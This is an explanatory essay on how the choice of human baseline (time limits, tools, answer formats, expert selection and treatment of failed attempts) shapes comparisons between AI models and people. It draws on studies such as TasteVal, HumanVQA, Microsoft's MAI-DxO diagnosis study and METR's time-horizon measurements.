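The average is 67%. The testers' real average must be lower, because many who finished a level needed more moves than the baseline. These five games were also easier than the other public ones, with a completion rate of 56% against 45% for the whole set, and the private games that GPT-6 Astra played are harder still. So even with the standard software, the model probably scored above the average tester, but well below the median finisher.

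The distinction mattered less by December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the software that preserves its reasoning. Even that score does not show how the model compares with the best human players, because a system that matches the median finisher on every level already scores 100%, the maximum. Comparing it with the best players would require looking at the number of moves on each level.

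### One attempt or many

A panel can solve more problems than any one of its members because each person can fail on different problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, held a contest on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and reported both the average team's score and the score of all teams combined. The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, so it can never be lower than the average. A model that scores between the two beats the average team but not the teams combined.

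A single attempt by a model is comparable to the average team's score. If researchers want to use the teams' combined score instead, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, they should give the model several attempts and score it the same way. It is just as misleading to claim that a model outperformed people when it had ten attempts at every problem and they had one each.

The ARC Prize panel rule shows how large the effect can be. A model with a 45% chance of finishing each game, the same as the average public tester, would finish 45% of the games in one attempt at each. If it had ten independent attempts at each game, and a game counted as solved when at least two succeeded, the formula above gives a score of 98%. Under the panel rule, the model would look almost the same as "humans" despite having only the ability of an average tester.

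Real attempts are not fully independent. The 20 people who judged each defendant in Dressel and Farid's experiment tended to make the same mistakes, and ten runs of one model may likewise fail for the same reason. Pooling answers from ten different people might therefore help more than pooling ten runs of the same model, even if one person and one run are equally good.

A combined score also differs from a majority vote because it gives credit when someone answers a question correctly, even if most people get it wrong. Giving that credit requires knowing which answer is right. In ARC-AGI-3, players learn this from the game, since they either reach the next level or don't. If several teams give different answers to an unsolved mathematics problem, a combined score measures whether any team found the correct answer, but not whether anyone could have picked it out.

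### The best of a few experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with the best recruited expert on each task, a higher baseline than a typical score. It tests the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is part of what researchers call taste. Each of the eight tasks is a small research problem in AI, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment, a separate AI system writes the code and runs it, and the results inform the next experiment. Each person or model has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

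The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 40/20, or 2. A second measure is the final score, regardless of time, on a scale where a crude solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
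|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 did better than the experts on both measures. For the other three models, the intervals include 1, so the data don't show whether they were better or worse than the best experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and a model's results varied greatly from one to the next.

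The multiplier for Opus 5.5 is partly indirect. Once a model passes the experts' best score, comparing it with them shows only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units, using models they could measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

The comparison favors the humans in one respect, because the human score on each task is the best of several attempts, whereas a model's score is its average over six. A model's score would be at least as high if its best attempts were used too. Models that did not clearly beat the best expert may still have beaten the average expert, particularly since the experts' results varied widely.

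However, the bar on each task is the best of only three attempts on average, because the 24 experts made 24 attempts across eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn guarantee only that at least two people tried each task. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 24 would be 1.95 above it. Having all 24 people attempt every task would have raised the bar considerably, but it would have required 192 attempts at an average cost of about $9,000 each.

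The higher bar's effect on the conclusion depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the best of a larger group were twice as efficient as the current baseline, models following this trend would match them about three months after matching the current baseline. Final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so models would take more than a year longer to reach a bar twice as high on that measure.

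The choice of experts may matter more than their number. The experts here had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. This makes them a far better comparison for AI research than crowd workers or students would be. But a paid attempt took a median of 67 hours, and people leading a major project at an AI company may not have that much time. A job at a famous laboratory also doesn't show that someone is among its best researchers.

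The experts were new to the problem and to the test software. The AI systems that checked their instructions rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per human attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejections were for incomplete descriptions. Their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten, so they were still learning to use the system. Rejected experiments didn't use up computing time, which limits the damage to their scores. A researcher who had worked on the same problem for years would also have known which ideas had already failed.

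Fable 5.1 was better on average, but not at every part of the work. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

Neither the models nor the experts produced anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions and all of the experts'. Most of the experts' submissions (72%) combined known methods, 20% adjusted an existing recipe, and 8% changed part of a known method. Nobody, human or AI, submitted a solution with a component that wasn't already in the literature. Beating this group of experts therefore doesn't show that a model could match a researcher who invents a new method.

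Accounting for cost would make the comparison more favourable to the model. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. This comparison is reasonable for a laboratory deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't measure the quality of one researcher's judgement.

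The results support the claim that on small, clearly scored AI research problems, Opus 5.5 uses computing time more efficiently than the best of about three qualified researchers working without AI help. The results don't show that it is better than the best researchers at AI companies, who also choose which problems to work on.

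## Time, tools and the form of the task

The same people score differently depending on how long they have, what they can consult and how they have to answer. *HumanVQA*, a study from the California Institute of Technology, measured these effects for questions about pictures. The researchers took 960 questions, 96 from each of ten benchmark sets, and reduced each to two possible answers. The questions tested such things as relations between objects, negation and small details in large photographs. The 153 participants (100 online, 20 in a laboratory and 33 in a separate test of the answer format) gave 35,136 answers.

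The researchers varied how long people saw the image and when they saw the question. The image stayed on screen for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or until the participant chose to continue. The question appeared only after the image, or both before and after it. Each person answered some questions under each of the four conditions. The online participants scored as follows.

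| Image shown for | Question shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as wanted | Before and after | 81.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the raw accuracies understate the difference between conditions. If people either know an answer or guess, they know 34% of the answers in the hardest condition and 62% in the easiest (twice their accuracy, minus 100 points). Seeing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they wanted, but only 1.8 when they had 80 milliseconds, presumably because they had no time to search.

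Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen scored higher than people who glimpsed the image and then read the question, but only six scored higher than people who read the question first and had unlimited time. Whether the other seven are above human level therefore depends on how much time people had and when they read the question, which most benchmark reports leave out. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and outscored people in every condition.

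Six of the 20 models convert the image into numbers before using the question, which resembles seeing a picture without knowing what to look for. These six scored between 57% and 64%, below people even in the hardest condition. The seven models whose standing changes therefore all process the image and the question together. For these models, people who know the question while they look are the fairer comparison, and *HumanVQA* recommends this condition as the standard.

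### Answer formats and published scores

The 33 people in the separate test answered 192 questions with their original two to five options. Human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than with two options, and model accuracy was 18 to 26 points lower.

People score lower with the original options than with two mostly because they make fewer lucky guesses. With the question first and unlimited time, they scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original ones, where guessing would score about 25%. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, then k + 0.5(1 − k) = 0.736 gives k = 47%, and k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.578 gives k = 44%, so they knew almost as much in both formats. The format does little to distort a comparison if people and models both use it. But a model that scored 65% with two options would seem to beat people who scored 57.8% with the original ones, even though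 people scored 73.6% with two.

Three of the ten benchmarks had a single published figure for human accuracy. Only one of those figures was close to the accuracy *HumanVQA* found, even in the easiest condition.

| Benchmark | Published human score | Question first, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 60.6% |

The comparison is rough because the published scores cover each benchmark's full set of questions in its original format. But the original formats of MMVP and V* were harder, which makes the gaps more surprising. MMVP gave credit only if both answers in a pair were right, and V* questions had more than two options.

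The screen probably explains why people scored only 60.6% on V*, little better than guessing. The questions concern small objects in large photographs, but participants saw every image at a width of 6.7 inches or less and could not zoom in. Six models beat people, but fewer might have done so if participants could have enlarged the images. Of the questions that the strongest models got right and most people missed, 76% came from V* and two other benchmarks that together supply only 30% of all the questions.

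Readers can rarely check for such problems. Of the 101 benchmark reports in the researchers' audit, 28 have a human baseline but don't even give the number of people tested. The researchers point out that missing details don't prove the testing was careless.

When the researchers told 12 models to answer as a person would in each viewing condition, the models' accuracy changed by at most three points between conditions, while real people's accuracy changed by 14. This is a reason to be careful with proposals, like that of Romero and colleagues, to estimate human scores with a language model.

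### Why the leader can change with the time limit

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems for human experts and AI agents (models that can run code and work through many steps). With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that the experts could also get help from language models, so the human baseline included some AI help.

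The lead changes when one side improves quickly and then levels off, while the other starts slowly and keeps improving. Suppose an agent scores 0.6(1 − e^(−t)) after *t* hours, while an expert spends the first hour reading the problem and setting up, and then scores 1.2(1 − e^(−(t − 1)/8)).

| Hours | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 1.18 |

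These curves are invented, but they follow the same pattern as RE-Bench and cross after about six and a half hours. A study with a four-hour limit would conclude that agents are better, and one with an eight-hour limit would conclude that humans are.

The crossing point depends on where the agent levels off. If the agent's ceiling rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the expert needs about 12 hours to catch up. If it rises to 1.2, the expert never does. A human lead that appears only with long time limits can therefore disappear once agents learn to use extra time.

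Research on agents has found both early plateaus and large gains from extra time. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research problems made most of their progress early and typically levelled off after about nine hours, then spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and nearly identical experiments. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write data for improving other models. Raising its time limit from 45 to 180 minutes almost tripled the model Kimi K3's score, from 0.184 to 0.541, so the 45-minute test was in large part measuring the time limit. The longer limit also changed which of three groups of tasks the model did best on.

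One agent can overtake another in the same way. After ten minutes on the scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable moved ahead at about 31 minutes. These figures come from partway through one-hour runs. An agent told it had only ten minutes might have worked differently, and so might a person.

Start-up time matters for agents too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that could hire up to eight others for a research task. The team did worse with a 3-minute limit, when it lost time to planning and coordination, but not with limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes.

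RE-Bench found that humans outperformed AI at long time limits, but that lead has disappeared in at least one newer comparison, on tasks with a clear score. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 on average finished ahead of the best expert on each task after both had used 40 hours of computing time.

In tests that METR reported in November 2026, people still did better than AI models on some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More time would help with such tasks only if the model could tell whether its work was improving.

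Researchers can avoid choosing a single time limit by measuring how long each side takes to reach the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this for people working with AI. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, so the figure may not apply to other work.

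### Doctors without colleagues or reference books

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) compared a Microsoft diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with 21 practising doctors. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or system starts with a short summary of the case, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request, and makes up a plausible result if the original article doesn't mention the test. Another language model grades the diagnosis.

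MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who keeps a list of likely diseases and one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, it diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396 for tests and visits. A more expensive version, which combined the answers of several such panels, reached 85.5%. The human doctors were right 19.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems' headline scores cover the full set. This difference didn't favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set.

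Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* described the system's accuracy as more than four times that of "a group of experienced physicians". The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but the group's accuracy was an average of their individual scores. Each worked alone, without search engines, language models or other outside sources of medical information.

Nori and colleagues had two reasons for this restriction. The cases are online, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might find the published answer. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability, and search engines now often show AI-generated summaries. The first reason justifies banning web searches, but not textbooks. An offline medical library would have let doctors look up unfamiliar diseases without revealing the answers.

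*Microsoft Says Its AI Medical Tool is 4x Better Than Doctors* objects that the doctors in the study worked without the help they normally have, which leaves it unclear how the system compares with real-world practice. Nori and colleagues accept much of this, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a whole hospital team. All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 in primary care, and in practice they might have referred many of these patients to a specialist. A BMJ blog post cites a 2025 analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was about as accurate as non-expert doctors but significantly less accurate than experts. Many of those systems were weaker than MAI-DxO, so the analysis is weak evidence of how MAI-DxO would do against specialists, but it shows how much the choice of doctors can matter.

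Time pressure may also have lowered the doctors' scores. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes per case. Like the participants without feedback in the recidivism experiments, they never learned whether they were right. The cases were also unusual, since the journal picks them for difficulty. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

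### How much normal resources help

The gap is so large that the restriction is unlikely to explain all of it. The best doctor got 41% right, while GPT-4o, a much weaker model than o3, got 49.3% without any special software. But other studies suggest that the restriction could explain much of the gap.

The most useful evidence comes from a randomised trial of a different system, a language model called RaDaR that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on rare diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 76 doctors each diagnosed five cases, first unaided and then with help. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 28.0% among doctors who could use only the internet, and from 13.3% to 49.4% among those who had both the internet and RaDaR.

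If internet access multiplied the Microsoft doctors' score by the same factor, it would rise from 19.9% to about 48%. MAI-DxO would still be far ahead, but it would be less than twice as accurate as the doctors instead of four times. This is only an illustration, because the cases and doctors were different, and part of the improvement may have come from a second attempt, since everyone started without help. The difference between the two groups' final scores is stronger evidence, because doctors were randomly assigned to get RaDaR or not. It shows that the model helped doctors who already had the internet, but not how accurate it would have been without the doctors. Doctors were also more often highly confident in their wrong diagnoses with RaDaR (66%) than without it (27%).

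Case information can matter as much as reference material. In *Multimodal AI diagnostic system for neuromyelitis optica based on ultrawide-field fundus photography*, six eye doctors looked for signs of an autoimmune disease in photographs of the retina. With only the photographs, the senior specialists were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the AI system in its first test. When they also had clinical information, they reached 98%, about the same as the system's 97.8% in its second test. The least experienced doctors improved more, from 33.3% to 70.2%, but still scored below the system.

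In *Specialized Large Language Model Outperforms Neurologists at Complex Diagnosis*, 13 neurologists earned 46% of the available marks for their initial lists of possible diagnoses. They earned 71% for their final diagnoses, when they had more test results and could consult outside resources. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes. Over both stages, the AI system scored 86% and the neurologists 55%.

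Microsoft's restriction was not unusual. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compared another system with nine doctors on 110 cases and also barred the doctors from using references or tools.

### The argument for equal footing

There is a serious argument for restricting people, or giving models extra help, when the aim is to compare abilities. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates competence (underlying knowledge or capacity) from performance (behaviour in a particular test). For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in the air. This suggests that they do know and simply have poor control of their hands.

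Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught it sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone applies this reasoning to image recognition. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. This difference between human and machine vision looked less deep after Elsayed and colleagues processed images with a model of the human retina before giving them to networks. The changes needed to fool these networks were visible to people, and also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.

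Answer formats can also create a false difference between people and networks. Some networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, classify certain abstract patterns as "crossword puzzle". No person would do this unprompted, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different tests for people and neural networks. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy seemed to fall only gradually, but the researchers who found this had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose the pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

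Some differences remained after these checks. For example, networks of the time performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. Firestone could not explain this by eyesight, answer format or a badly matched task, and took it as evidence of a real difference.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Lampinen made a similar argument about language models. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, such as "The letters that the clerk whom the managers trust files are old", where "are" belongs to "letters" and "files" to "clerk". But the people had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the test sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen gave models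 a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

The examples may have taught the models something as well as showing them what the task was. But the people's training may have done the same, so this is no reason to give such help to only one side. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people had a better grasp of grammar than models, though it doesn't prove that their grasp is the same.

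Tools raise the same problem. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at puzzles about how one string of letters relates to another. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting letter positions, which models of the time did badly unless they could run a program. People had to keep track of positions too, but they could look back at the alphabet. Whether the models should have been allowed to run a program depends on whether the test is meant to measure counting or reasoning by analogy.

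Millière and Rathkopf make the same point about time. A reasoning model works through a problem by generating text before it answers, and cutting that text short can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A low score under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The same applies to a doctor who spends 12 minutes on a case that took a hospital weeks.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns of a related bias, in which researchers compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. They often accept the human score without the scrutiny they give the machine's.

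### Testing people as they really work

These arguments are convincing for questions about ability, but a hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic system needs to compare its current results, from doctors who look things up and ask colleagues, with the results it would get with the system. Even if doctors do well only because they have references, this comparison is still valid, because they will have references at work.

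In Microsoft's comparison, the ban on searching put the doctors at a greater disadvantage than MAI-DxO, although it applied to both and so looks fair by the first standard. A language model absorbs a large amount of medical writing in training, while doctors learn partly how to find and use information they haven't memorised. Looking something up is arguably one of a doctor's abilities, so banning it excludes part of their competence from the test. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose difficult written cases better than generalists working from memory, but not that it is four times as accurate as medical care.

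A realistic test would also need realistic conditions for the system. In Microsoft's test, every question got a clear answer in clinical language, every test was available at once, and no patient forgot a symptom. Giving the doctors their normal resources but keeping the simulated patient would answer only part of the hospital's question, because it wouldn't show how the system performs with real patients.

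Normal working conditions are also hard to define. They vary between a rural clinic and a teaching hospital, and Nori and colleagues suggest that their results may be most relevant to doctors in remote or poorly equipped places, who have less help available. They also change over time. Many people now use AI at work, so testing them under normal conditions may mean giving them a model much like the one being evaluated. The experts in RE-Bench could already use AI in 2024, whereas *WeirdML Time Horizons* defines its baseline as a typical AI researcher with no AI help. A baseline that includes AI help suits an employer deciding whether to replace staff who already use AI. A baseline without it is better for tracking what models can do compared with people alone, because it doesn't rise each time people get a better model.

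## When human working time is the unit of measurement

METR measures a task's difficulty by the working time people need to complete it, whereas most evaluations compare a model's score with a human score. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

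The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long people take to do the tasks, not how long the model works, so timing different people would give the same model a different horizon. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds, while the hardest took many hours.

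The researchers first timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They then took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up after five, the task's length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours, and the fourth person doesn't count. Next, AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt either passed or failed. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

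p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length in human time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit chooses *h* and β separately for each model. When t = h, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If METR had timed people who work four times as fast, the same tasks would count as 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks. The model's 50% horizon would then be one hour, even though its results had not changed.

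At its horizon, a model succeeds about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some task lengths do not come from this procedure. The RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours because that was the time limit, and an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. For 21 other tasks, the researchers had no usable human times and estimated each length themselves.

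### The 2026 updates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and revised the human times for 26 existing ones. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These shifts shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs.

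The strongest models soon outgrew this set too. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally. A METR (2026) analysis published the same month shows how unstable the estimate was. When the analyst counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's record improved but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it further into long tasks, where there was little data.

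In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Newsroom America reports that the November update added tasks METR estimated would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR's timed participants are mostly contractors who have about five years' relevant experience but have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity matters by having both outside contractors and the code's maintainers try to fix real issues from one of METR's own repositories. They had times from both groups for only four issues. A contractor's fix scored 1 if the maintainers could accept it as it was and 0.25 if it needed minor changes first.

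| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

According to the paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the 27-hour horizon is based on contractors' times, and maintainers would have been faster by the same factor on every task, the horizon would shrink to between 1.5 hours (27/18) and 5.4 hours (27/5).

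If the horizon doubles every *d* months, dividing it by a constant *k* delays every milestone by d × log₂(k) months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, dividing by 5 adds a delay of 8.4 months, and dividing by 18 adds 15 months. The doubling time doesn't change, because every horizon is divided by the same number. In this example, a change of baseline that reduces a 27-hour horizon, more than three working days, to a morning's work or less delays the 27-hour milestone by about a year.

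But four issues are far too few to establish a ratio between contractor and maintainer times, and the ratio may not be constant. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on all four issues, including the one that took a maintainer 20 minutes. This looks more like a fixed delay of about 80 minutes for learning the code. If that were the whole difference, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer nearly 26. Since the other three issues each took a maintainer five minutes, the evidence for a fixed delay depends on the single longer issue.

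The gap should also be smaller on METR's main tasks, because their designers tried to make them self-contained. People still needed time to get started, though. In recordings of 50 attempts, they spent 25% to 75% of their time on the 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The contractors' times were the better guide to what the AI models could do. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for one that takes an hour and a half. However, contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled to work within a larger body of code.

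METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. This is the right baseline for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but a company choosing between a model and the engineer who wrote the code needs to know how long that engineer would take.

### When the gap depends on the length of the task

If the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time changes with task length, the choice of baseline affects the time horizon's growth rate as well as its level. Suppose contractors need 80 minutes more than maintainers on every task because they have to get started on unfamiliar work. A horizon that grows 13.5-fold in contractor time, from 2 to 27 hours, then grows more than 38-fold in maintainer time, from 40 minutes to 25.7 hours.

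Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer would take after having a few hours to learn the code. METR had contractors try four of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, compared with about 4 for the estimates. On two problems rated at one to four hours, the contractors took between two and three hours, close to the estimate. With the estimated times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The two sets also contain different problems, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

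The gap could also widen as tasks get longer, since a large project may take weeks to learn. Suppose the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time rose by 15% with each doubling of task length. Every time the horizon doubled in contractor time, it would grow by a factor of only 2/1.15 = 1.74 in maintainer time, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.5.

Forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors that scale every horizon by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1's release. If all the horizons were really half as long, that would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were really twice as long, that would add 4.8 years.

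### People who fail or give up

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, which came from RE-Bench and a larger set called HCAST. METR excluded the failed attempts when calculating task lengths, partly because estimating how success depends on time for every task would require far more attempts. It also considered many of the failures irrelevant to AI, such as those where people lacked the expertise or got bored.

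The pay for HCAST tasks encouraged people to give up. Participants earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others, so someone stuck on a long task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to another task. RE-Bench participants were instead asked to get the best score they could in eight hours.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the longest are often the ones who drop out. This makes the models' time horizons too short. The bias is probably worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The contractors' lack of context has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer.

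Kwa and colleagues also fitted the same kind of curve to the participants' own successes and failures. The participants' horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues warn that this figure is artificially low because of the payment scheme and is not directly comparable with the models' horizons. A model with a two-hour horizon has therefore not necessarily overtaken skilled engineers.

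*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect human results are a better standard than a fixed 50%. If people themselves fail most of the longest tasks, requiring a model to pass half of them asks more of it than of a person. The post proposes a horizon relative to people, and the natural way to calculate one is to find the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. If both curves are logistic, with parameters h_m and β_m for the model and h_p and β_p for people, they cross where

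log t = (β_m log h_m − β_p log h_p) / (β_m − β_p).

When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so tiny changes in the data greatly change the crossing point. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.40, and a model has a horizon of five hours. The curves cross at about 620 hours if the model's slope is 0.50 and at about 76,000 hours if it is 0.45.

The measure proved just as unstable in practice. The horizon in the title of the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is more than 800,000 years. If better-paid people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The post accepts that METR needs better human baselines, but notes that this assumption moves the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. The date may well be steadier than the horizon,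 but both rely on human failure rates that METR considers distorted.

### How far other errors move the result

Completion times vary greatly even among people who all succeed at a task. METR's March analysis estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If errors are independent, averaging four people's times would narrow this to a factor of about 1.7. When researchers estimate the length without timing anyone, 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four.

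These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times are too high, just as the top scorers on an exam tend to have been lucky. METR therefore thinks the estimated horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results and also took failed attempts into account. The table converts both sets of estimates into months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

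| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| Take failed attempts into account (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% longer | 1.3–2.0 ahead |
| Shift all times by the typical spread between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4.3 ahead or behind |
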